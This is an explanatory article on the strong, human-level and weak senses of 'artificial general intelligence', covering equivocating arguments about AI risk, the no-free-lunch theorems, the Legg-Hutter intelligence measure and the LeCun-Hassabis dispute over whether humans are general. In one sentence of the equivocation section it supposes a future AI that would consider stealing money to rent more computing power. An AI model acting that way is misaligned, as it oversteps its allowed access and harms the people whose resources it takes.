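# Strong and weak senses of artificial general intelligence, and arguments that shift between them

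## What "general" can mean in artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that can do many kinds of work instead of one. People most often use it for AI that would match humans across the range of mental tasks. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often use the term for this "human-level" goal, and argue that the emphasis on AGI has not helped the field agree on what it is aiming at. Other writers set the bar far higher or far lower. Depending on the writer, AGI is impossible, some years away, or already available on a phone.

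Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, discussed two of these meanings in a 2022 interview on Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*. He said AGI cannot exist if it means "literally good at anything", because the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning or search method does equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. The passage appears in *Response to Blake Richards*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Richards said there is no such proof for the tasks people might actually want done. Humans are "a proof of concept", he said, so a system as general as a person is possible, and perhaps one that is somewhat more general. He still doubted that any single system would do everything people could want of it.

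Richards also dislikes the term for another reason. In a 2023 interview, which Losey (2023) quotes in *The Insights of Neuroscientist Blake Richards and the Terrible Bad Decision*, he said that intelligence is "necessarily a multifaceted thing" and that he saw no way to measure AGI as a single quantity. He said one could instead apply a huge collection of different metrics to a system, and the more of them it improved on, the closer one might say it had come to AGI. On that view, generality comes in degrees, and there is no particular point at which a system becomes general.

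### What are the three senses?

AGI in the strong sense, also called universal intelligence, is a system that performs well at every possible task. These tasks include many that nobody would ever ask for, such as continuing a sequence whose rule changes each time someone works it out. In *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, Togelius (2025) asks what the "everything" in "an AI system that can do everything" would be, and says that AGI is undefinable.

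In the human-level sense, AGI is a system that can do, or learn to do, the cognitive tasks that humans can. A speaker on a World Economic Forum podcast similarly described AGI as a system that learns and applies knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a human's. Because the definition includes learning, a machine that has never seen a tax return can still qualify if it could handle one after some study, as a person can.

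In the weak sense, AGI is a system that handles many kinds of task, including some its makers did not specifically build it for. The essay *AGI is Here* openly uses the term in roughly this sense. It calls today's models "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label, and contrasts them with "the whole thing", which would also need continuous learning, every kind of perception and a robot body.

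The word "general" is itself ambiguous. Byrnes distinguishes "general" as in "not specific" ("in general, Boston has nice weather") from "general" as in "universal" (a general proof of a theorem). Only the universal sense rules out exceptions. Byrnes is content with the term AGI as long as people take "general" to mean "not specific." The human-level and weak senses of AGI use the word that way, while the strong sense takes it to mean "universal."

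Breadth also differs from level of skill. Musser's September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* gives two examples. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely string words together. The weak sense requires breadth but hardly any skill, and the human-level sense requires both. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean artificial superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. Even that would fall short of the strong sense, because a machine could beat every human at everything humans do and still fail at the strange tasks that no human has any use for.

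### How do familiar cases come out?

The table places five cases under each sense. The last two cases are people, who are not artificial, so those rows show only whether a machine with the same abilities would count.

| | Strong sense | Human-level sense | Weak sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | No | No | No |
| Large language model | No | Disputed | Yes |
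| One adult | No | Yes, if the standard is one person | Yes |
| All of humanity | No | Yes | Yes |

The calculator and the chess engine are too narrow to qualify, however well they perform. Every entry in the first column is "No" because the theorems apply to any way of learning, including a civilisation's.

A language model meets the weak sense fairly easily, because its makers first train it to predict the next word in a text and it turns out to be able to do many other things. For that reason, Musser recounts, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Whether the best current models also meet the human-level sense is disputed, even within one company. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the era of AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese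 technology press, reports that about a week earlier chief executive Sam Altman had said the company was not quite there, and that chief research officer Mark Chen said it was 80% of the way. Academics disagree as well. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an article crediting current language models with general intelligence, while the preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* calls such reports greatly exaggerated.

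The single adult is a hard case because "the tasks that humans can do" doesn't specify which humans. If it means everything that any human can do, no individual meets the standard, since no one can learn it all, and a machine would have to be able to do more than any one person to pass. The standard is much lower if it means what one ordinary adult can do. In a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) thought that tests for human-level AGI might be relatively straightforward, and gave the example of a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university, though these require very different levels of ability.

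Richards himself said that human society as a whole is good at both art and science because it calls on different specialists for each, and he wondered how far one would call that an AGI. Byrnes answered that he would call it one without hesitation. In his view, an AI that can find or build whatever tools and helpers it lacks, including other AIs, is exactly what the term should bring to mind.

Writers who don't say which sense of "general" they mean can disagree sharply about whether people are general. A 2019 essay, *Artificial general intelligence is here and it's useless*, counts 7,714,576,923 AGIs on Earth, one for each human then alive. Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, writes that he does not believe humans are AGIs. The two writers could still agree entirely about what people can do, because the essay's count makes sense on the human-level reading and Rao's denial makes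 sense on the strong one. Rao also doubts that the concept is well posed at all.

### Where did the term come from?

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. His use of the phrase went largely unnoticed. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the working title was "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Huxiu adds that Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer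 Yudkowsky took part in the discussion, and that Gubrud pointed out in an online forum some years later that he had used the phrase first.

The phrase caught on among computer scientists frustrated with how narrow their field had become, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* explains. By 2011 Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were calling it the emerging term of art for "real" AI, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the word.

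Gubrud's description and the plan of the book both fit the human-level sense or something above it, but not the strong sense. Goertzel says the word "general" is a weak point of the name because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", though he adds that some systems can be more general than others. A proof that AGI in the strong sense is impossible therefore does not apply to what the people who spread the term set out to build.

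### Is this the same as "strong AI" and "weak AI"?

Artificial general intelligence is not the same as "strong AI" in the philosophical sense, although the terms are easy to confuse. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel wanted to name, but Goertzel decided against the term for two reasons. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the people who had built existing systems. The phrase also already had a meaning in philosophy. Goertzel explains that John Searle used it for the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it really has one.

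Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* notes that some sources use "strong AI" as a synonym for AGI, while some academic sources reserve it for programs that have conscious experience and call programs without it "weak AI". Searle's distinction is about whether a program has a mind, whereas the strong and weak senses of AGI are about how many tasks a system can do. A conscious program that could only play chess would be strong AI for Searle but not AGI in any of the three senses, and an unconscious program that could do every desk job would be weak AI but also AGI in the human-level sense.

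### How can an argument shift between senses?

In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument that is valid only if the sense stays the same. A textbook example is the argument that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. "Light" means "not heavy" in the first premise and "pale" in the second, and the conclusion is false because crows have black feathers.

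A reader can check an argument about AGI for this fault by writing the sense beside each use of the word, then keeping to one sense throughout and seeing whether all the premises are still true. In the first model argument below, each premise is marked with the sense in which it is most plausible.

1. AGI is impossible. (Strong sense)
2. The danger that people fear is AGI. (Human-level sense)
3. So there is no danger.

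If AGI has the strong sense in both premises, the first is true but the second is false, because people who warn about AI are not picturing a machine that excels at every conceivable puzzle. Byrnes, for example, is thinking of systems that could do every part of his own job, or that would consider stealing money to rent more computing power. If AGI has the human-level sense in both, the second premise fairly describes what they fear, but the first is unsupported, since the existence of humans shows that this much generality is possible. In the weak sense, the first premise is plainly false. No single sense makes both premises true, so the argument fails.

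Richards does not argue this way. He says that the theorems concern all possible tasks and that the tasks people care about are a different matter. His lack of alarm rests instead on a prediction, reported in Trazzi's write-up of the interview, *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, that an AI which is very good at writing code will not thereby become good at other things. For that reason, he does not expect runaway self-improvement. He may be wrong, but this is a forecast about AI systems, and evidence can count for or against it.

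The second model argument starts from the opposite claim.

1. AGI exists. (Weak sense)
2. AGI was supposed to transform the world. (Human-level sense)
3. No such transformation has happened.
4. So the warnings were wrong.

In the weak sense, the first premise is true, but the second is inaccurate because the forecasts were about machines that can do what people do, not about any program that can do many different tasks. In the human-level sense, the second premise is fair, but the first is disputed. Even if the first premise were true in that sense, the conclusion would also require that enough time had passed for the effects to show, and that a warning about what might happen is wrong if it has not happened yet.

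The opening premises of the two arguments contradict each other if AGI means the same thing in both. Someone can accept both that AGI is impossible and that it exists only by using the strong sense in the first claim and the weak sense in the second.

In a comment under *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes made up a shorter argument similar to the second one: GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, is fairly general, so it can be called AGI; GPT-3 is not dangerous; therefore AGI is not dangerous. He called this silly, because whether GPT-3 counts as AGI doesn't affect what a more capable machine would do.

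The 2019 essay that counts humans as AGIs does not equivocate, although its opening makes it look as if it does. It begins by saying that AGI is already here, that nobody complains of a shortage of people, and that the supposed threat from AGI is a myth. But it then considers machines more intelligent than any human, which it calls "superhuman" AGI, and gives separate reasons for doubting that they would matter much: nobody can define or test such intelligence, and progress depends more on time and resources than on intelligence. Its author also told a critic in the comments that the opening was only a premise for what followed. The critic's main objection was that artificial minds could be faster, cheaper and better coordinated than people even if they were no smarter. That disagreement is about what the machines could do, and it would remain if both sides stopped using the term AGI.

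## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Richards's claim that AGI in the strong sense is impossible rests on the no-free-lunch theorems. The two best-known ones date from the 1990s, and the mathematician David Wolpert worked on both. One is about supervised learning, in which a program uses examples with known answers to predict the answers for new cases. The other is about optimisation, in which a program tries options in search of the best one.

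### What is the theorem for supervised learning?

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training examples. Loosely speaking, he showed that for any two algorithms there are "as many" possible truths on which the first does better as there are on which the second does. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simpler version, which comes to this:

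$$\frac{1}{|Y|^{|X|}}\sum_{f} L_A(f, X_m) = \frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

- $X$ is the finite set of possible inputs, and $|X|$ is how many there are.
- $Y$ is the finite set of labels an input can have, and $|Y|$ is how many there are.
- $f$ is a function that gives every input its true label. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ such functions, and the sum runs over all of them.
- $X_m$ is the set of training inputs, whose labels the learner has seen.
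- $A$ is the learning algorithm, a fixed rule that turns the seen labels into a prediction for each unseen input.
- $L_A(f, X_m)$ is the share of unseen inputs that $A$ gets wrong when the true function is $f$.

The left side is the average error of $A$ over all possible functions, each counted equally. The right side does not depend on $A$. With two labels it is one half, so every algorithm has the same average error as tossing a coin.

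Errors on inputs from the training set don't count, since a learner could avoid those by memorising the answers. Wolpert's own theorem is more general and also covers noisy data, where the same input can have different labels. The version above treats all mistakes as equally bad, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) note in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the result does not necessarily hold for other ways of measuring error.

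### A worked example

Suppose there are only three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1. A function is then a string of three digits, such as 010, and there are eight possible functions. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third.

Two functions are still possible at that point. If the learner has seen 00, for instance, the true function is either 000 or 001, and any prediction will be right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true after 01, 10 and 11, so every fixed rule is right for exactly four of the eight functions.

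Now suppose that some functions are more likely than others. The functions 000 and 111 have probability 0.3 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.4 equally, about 0.067 each. The table compares two rules. When the two seen labels agree, "repeat" predicts the same label again and "switch" predicts the opposite one. Both predict 0 when the seen labels differ.

| Labels seen | Functions still possible | Their probabilities | "Repeat" is right for | "Switch" is right for |
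|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 0.3, 0.067 | 000 | 001 |
| 11 | 111, 110 | 0.3, 0.067 | 111 | 110 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 0.067, 0.067 | 010 | 010 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 0.067, 0.067 | 100 | 100 |

Adding up the probabilities shows that "repeat" is right about 73% of the time and "switch" about 27%. When the first two labels agree, the third agrees with them about 82% of the time, so the seen labels are evidence about the unseen one. With equal probabilities, the third label would agree 50% of the time, and the seen labels would provide no evidence about it.

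Which rule uneven probabilities favour depends on which sequences are more likely. If 001 and 110 had the 0.3 each, "switch" would be right 73% of the time. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) makes the same point about search methods. To choose an algorithm, one has to know or assume something about which problems are common, not just that real problems are unevenly distributed. He also proves that the algorithms tie again if one averages evenly over all the possible ways of distributing the probabilities.

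### What does the even average assume?

The tie comes from counting every function equally, because most functions have no pattern. This is easier to see with 1,000 inputs than with three, since each function is then a list of 1,000 digits, all 0s and 1s. A few lists have short descriptions, such as "all ones", but there are far fewer short descriptions than lists. Fewer than one list in 500 has a description, also written in 0s and 1s, that is at least ten digits shorter than the list itself. The rest look like coin tosses, and an equal average over all functions is almost entirely an average over these.

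Lattimore and Hutter use the colour of the sky to illustrate the problem. If people have seen a blue sky for the last thousand years, and every possible history of sky colours counts equally, then tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, drawing on earlier critics, say that averaging in this way amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally well.

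Wolpert argued in the 1990s that the burden of proof is on people who use a particular algorithm. They have no formal justification for it, he said, unless they can show that it suits the real distribution of problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify the even distribution, and that it isn't clear what it would mean for the problems in the universe to come from any distribution. In his 2020 chapter, Wolpert says that he uses the even distribution as a tool for comparing algorithms, and that the theorems are not a reason to assume it.

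The two sides agree about more than this suggests. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every method that draws conclusions from data alone must have an inductive bias, a set of assumptions that leads it to prefer some predictions to others that fit the data equally well. In the example, "repeat" and "switch" have opposite biases. Even cross-validation, a standard scientific practice, has one. It tests several algorithms on data held back from training and chooses the one that does best. Wolpert points out that choosing the one that does worst would succeed just as often over all possible problems. Nobody does this, and he remarks that nobody argues about the assumption behind avoiding it, although that assumption is very hard to write down.

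The theorem is also compatible with the guarantees that learning theorists prove for standard methods. A common method is to take a fixed list of candidate rules and pick the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that its expected error on new data exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of candidates and $n$ is the number of training examples. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about two percentage points. The guarantee holds however one weights the possible truths. Under the even average, though, the best rule on such a list is itself hardly better than a coin toss, so coming close to it is worth very little.

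### What is the theorem for optimisation?

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. Here a program tries points one at a time, finds out the cost of each, and uses the costs so far to choose the next point. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem in a form that, with one symbol changed, is as follows:

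$$\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(V(f,m,a))\big)=\sum_{f}\delta\big(k,\,c(V(f,m,b))\big)$$

- $f$ is a function that gives each point in a finite search space one of a finite set of costs. The sums run over all such functions.
- $a$ and $b$ are any two search algorithms that never try the same point twice.
- $m$ is the number of points tried so far.
- $V(f,m,a)$ is the list of costs that $a$ has found after $m$ tries on $f$.
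- $c$ is any way of scoring such a list, for example by the lowest cost in it.
- $k$ is any score.
- $\delta$ is 1 if the two things in its brackets are equal and 0 if they are not.

Each side of the theorem's equation counts the functions on which an algorithm scores exactly $k$. Because these counts are equal, any two algorithms get every score equally often, which is a stronger result than having the same average. If the aim is to find a low point, an algorithm that heads downhill does no better over all functions than one that heads uphill.

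Wolpert and Macready measure effort by the number of different points an algorithm tries, not by computing time. They also leave out methods such as branch and bound, which rule out groups of options by using the known costs of partial solutions. The theorem applies to black-box search, where trying points is the only way to learn about the problem.

The theorem can also hold for sets smaller than that of all possible functions. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version, in which any two algorithms tie over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any member function's values among the points always gives a function in the set.

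Suppose, for example, that exactly one of four points hides a prize. There are four such functions, and shuffling any of them always produces one of the four. Every search order takes 2.5 tries on average to find the prize. Now add a fifth function, with prizes at both point 1 and point 2. The set is no longer closed, because shuffling the new function can move the prizes to points 1 and 3, and that function is not in the set. If all five are equally likely, searching in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 takes 2.2 tries on average to find a prize, and searching in the reverse order takes 2.6.

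Closed sets are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed when there are three points and two possible costs. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are. Real problems also tend to have features that a shuffle would destroy. For example, if the costs of neighbouring points never differ by the largest possible amount, the set can't be closed, since some shuffle would put the highest cost next to the lowest. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) concludes that the sets of functions people care about are never closed, so algorithms can beat random search on them. Igel and Toussaint are more cautious. They think the lack of closure makes only a "Free Appetizer" possible, since it doesn't show that the advantage is large or which algorithm has it.

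When functions are not equally likely, all search algorithms still tie if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. The three-input example with uneven probabilities meets this condition, because 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely, and so are 011, 101 and 110. Someone looking for a 1 could therefore check the inputs in any order and do equally well, even though "repeat" is far better than "switch" at predicting the third label.

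### Are there results that need no average?

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), the philosopher Gordon Belot collects and extends results that do not depend on any weighting of problems, and calls them "absolute". He considers a learner that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and predicts each digit before it appears. The learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right.

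Whatever method a learner uses to predict a sequence, the sequences on which it eventually stops making mistakes are countable, meaning they could be put in a numbered list. The sequences on which it fails are uncountable, so no such list could hold them all. This is because once the learner stops making mistakes, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. Each sequence on which it succeeds is therefore determined by a finite opening string, and there are only countably many finite strings.

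Belot also shows that every method has an "evil twin", which makes the opposite prediction every time and succeeds on none of the sequences where the original method does. For example, a method that always predicts 1 succeeds on the sequences that end in an unbroken run of 1s, while its twin succeeds on those that end in an unbroken run of 0s.

Any method can also be improved so that it handles more sequences and still handles all the ones it did before. Belot pairs it with a second method that handles some additional sequences, and switches between the two after each mistake. The combined method eventually stops making mistakes on any sequence that either method would eventually get right. Some methods are therefore strictly better than others, although none is best, whereas in Wolpert's result all methods are equal.

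A looser standard of success doesn't help much. If the learner may keep making mistakes as long as their share shrinks to zero, it succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but these form what topologists call a meagre set, which is negligible compared with the set of failures. If both the learner and the sequences must be computable, successes and failures are equally numerous, so Belot needs a more technical notion of size to show that successes are rare.

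A critic can reject Wolpert's even average, but these results show that no choice of weights will produce a method that succeeds on every sequence. The results don't show how often a learner would encounter the sequences that defeat it. An uncountable set can have probability zero, so a learner that fails on almost every conceivable sequence might succeed on every one it encounters.

### How does the Legg-Hutter measure avoid the even average?

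Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right.

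There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights cannot add up to one. Legg and Hutter instead give more weight to simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test is supposed to answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, but its next value is 58. The expected answer is 10 because the rule behind it is simpler.

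Their measure is:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
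- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's intelligence score.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment that needs a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. As in the three-input example, the patterned cases get most of the weight, so a method that looks for patterns can outperform one that doesn't.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that in supervised learning with two labels, if simpler functions get more weight and there are enough inputs, some algorithm gets less than half of its predictions wrong on average. The algorithm in their proof predicts 1 if every label so far has been 1. They call the result extremely weak because the error may be only slightly below one half. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) has a similar theorem for search, where the advantage may also be small.

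Wolpert doesn't regard such results as refutations, because they assume particular weights and his theorems allow for differences between algorithms under such assumptions. He is right about the logic, but that doesn't settle whether the weights are good ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

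Despite its name, the universal intelligence measure does not require an agent to be good at everything, whereas AGI in the strong sense does. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that no agent can score 1, because some environments never give a reward, no matter what the agent does. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, but no computer can run it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that the score is computable only in the limit, by ever closer approximation, which makes it hard to turn into a usable test.

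### Why does the reference machine matter?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on the language. An environment that requires a long program on one machine may require only a short one on another, where it will have a much larger weight. The definition does not determine which machine to use.

Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take an AIXI agent built for one machine and describe an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and every other first action leads to full reward forever. One can then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. All other environments keep some weight, so the new measure still meets the definition. The AIXI agent, which was the most intelligent possible under the old measure,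 scores at most 0.001 under the new one, while agents that start with a different action score at least 0.999. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score.

The choice of machine can matter more for an agent that acts than for a program that only predicts a sequence. Changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a fixed number of bits, so the predictor makes at most a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent can do worse, because a single early action may put all later rewards out of reach, and the agent may never get evidence that its predictions are wrong. Leike and Hutter describe an AIXI agent whose weights make it expect zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary routine. As long as the routine yields reasonably good rewards, the agent never tries anything else, so it never tests that expectation.

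They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. They built the machines in their proofs to give absurd results, and they themselves call those machines unnatural. The proofs don't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real agents very differently. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the machine be easy to simulate on a standard machine doesn't solve this problem, since someone would have to choose the standard machine.

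### Do neural networks prefer simple functions?

Current language models are neural networks, and their inductive bias is harder to identify than that of a rule like "repeat". Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention a continuing debate about why deep neural networks do so well on new data, and say that for these networks it is difficult to separate the general method from the assumptions built into it. A large network's ability to represent almost any function does not explain its success, because many functions fit the training data but give different outputs on other inputs. There must also be some reason why training tends to find a function that works on new cases.

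Part of the reason may be that networks favour simple functions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) found that language models tend to produce sequences of low complexity even before training, when their internal settings are random. It also found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields, which suggests that one bias can be useful for many kinds of problem.

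Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn functions from strings of 0s and 1s to a single 0 or 1, as in the three-input example but with longer strings. They found that the networks' bias toward simple functions was strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. They attribute the networks' success to this bias together with structure in the data. If the functions were chosen at random, with every possible function equally likely, this bias would not help, and the networks would do no better on unseen inputs than a coin toss.

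## Whether no free lunch makes AGI impossible

People often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that AGI cannot exist. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No method is best at every possible problem.
2. AGI would have to be best at every possible problem.
3. So AGI is impossible.

### Which senses of AGI does the argument rule out?

The premise about methods is true whatever AGI means. If one method did at least as well as another on every function and better on some, its average over all functions would be higher, and the theorem for supervised learning rules that out. A method that does better than another on some functions therefore does worse than it on others.

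Even AGI in the strong sense only has to be good at every possible task, not the best at all of them. The no free lunch argument still shows that it is impossible. When there are two labels, being good at a task must at least mean beating a coin toss. No method beats a coin toss on average over all functions, so no method can beat it on every function.

Most functions have no pattern and would never come up in practice, but a system that fails on them still isn't good at every possible task. The forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* calls the theorem a very bad argument against AGI because the theorem is about predicting random, evenly distributed data. That is a fair reply if "AGI" is used in the human-level or weak sense, but the strong sense includes the random data too.

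Togelius agrees that no system could solve every possible problem within a fixed time. He adds that we don't know what kind of space would contain every possible problem. The proof doesn't depend on such a space, because yes-or-no questions about a finite list of inputs are among the possible problems, and a system that can't be good at all of those can't be good at everything.

AGI doesn't have to succeed at every possible problem in either the human-level sense or the weak sense, so the premise about AGI is false in both senses and the argument fails. Adding the premise that human tasks are a fair sample of all possible tasks wouldn't fix the argument, because human tasks are full of patterns and almost all possible functions have none.

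The theorems apply to brains as well as computers, so if they ruled out a machine that could do what people do, they would rule out human intelligence too. They also allow one learner to beat another at everything anyone cares about. Humans are better than apes at chemistry, traffic management and conversation, and apes have no advantage in some other useful subject to compensate. Any offsetting advantage can lie entirely in the patternless tasks.

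### Does Richards equivocate?

Richards avoids this mistake. He says the proof doesn't cover the tasks people might want done, and he argues about those separately. In the interview, he doubted that any one system would predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. He expected different AI systems for science, robotics and conversation. His evidence was about transfer, the extent to which training on one task helps with another. He said large language models had transferred impressively to other language tasks and a little way beyond, but nobody had convincingly shown transfer to every task people might want done. He also cited Gato, a DeepMind model that used one network for games, conversation and controlling a robot arm. He read DeepMind's data as showing that training within one domain still gave better transfer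 than training across all of them.

Richards changes the set of tasks openly, so he is not equivocating. His conclusion is also compatible with AGI in the human-level sense, which he accepts is possible. Hardly anyone could do everything on his list, so he is doubting that a system could have a wider range of abilities than an individual human.

The transfer evidence is less conclusive than Richards suggests. With a fixed amount of training, more relevant examples should help more, so the Gato result does not show that broad training stops helping as systems grow. He was also speaking in 2022, and single models can now do a much wider range of work.

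Richards also said that a learning algorithm that is a jack of all trades would be "just mediocre at everything". This could mislead, because it suggests that getting better at one useful task must make an algorithm worse at another, which the theorem doesn't imply. In the three-input example, the rule "repeat" correctly predicts the third label of both 000 and 111, although these functions differ on every input. Its wrong predictions for 001 and 110 offset these correct ones.

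The loss of accuracy on functions nobody cares about can also be tiny. Suppose that one possible function in a million is a task people care about, and that a method gets 90% of unseen cases right on those. To average 50% over all functions, it must get 49.99996% right on the rest, which is almost exactly as good as a coin toss.

### Are humans general?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, accepts that humans are not general either. Richards named him as a source of the argument. In December 2025, LeCun said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. For example, he said "we suck"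 at chess because the brain doesn't have enough memory to explore the branching lines of play as a machine can.

In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he rejects "the word general" because no system can solve every problem in the world, and he gave the no-free-lunch theorems as one reason. He therefore thinks AGI is impossible in the strong sense but expects it in the human-level sense. Someone who heard only the podcast remark could easily think he had ruled out both. He also called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional, but his reason was that the real world is too complicated for the methods behind language models.

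Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, which is what the theorems require. But he called brains "extremely general" because in theory a system like the brain is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He added that it was amazing that humans had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

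LeCun and three co-authors answered in February 2026 with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, but they take Hassabis to mean by general intelligence the ability to adapt to any computable task given enough time and resources. They deny confusing the two, since they say humans have neither. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

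Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest player of all time, yet computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

That is true, but it is evidence about skill more than breadth. Someone who loses to a machine can still play chess. The example shows that humans are not the best at everything, but the human-level sense of AGI does not require them to be, because its standard is human performance. Echolocation, which they also mention, is a better example of humans' narrow range, because bats depend on it and most people can hardly do it at all.

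They also object that it is circular to define generality in human terms and then treat humans as the model of generality. This would be a good objection to someone who claimed to have discovered that humans are general, but it has less force against someone who just uses "AGI" as a name for machines that can do what humans can, as LeCun says most people do.

| | What "general" means | Are humans general? | Could a machine match humans? |
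|---|---|---|---|
| Richards | A matter of degree; "literally good at anything" is impossible | To some degree | Yes |
| LeCun | Able to solve every problem | No | Yes |
| Hassabis | Able in principle to learn anything computable | Yes, approximately | Yes |
| Byrnes | Not specific to particular tasks | Yes | Yes |

The middle columns differ, but all four men think a machine could match humans, and none believes the theorems prevent human-level AGI.

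### Does it help to appeal to Turing machines?

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can run any program. Hassabis wrote that human brains and the large models behind today's AI are "approximate Turing Machines", and concluded from this that both are general.

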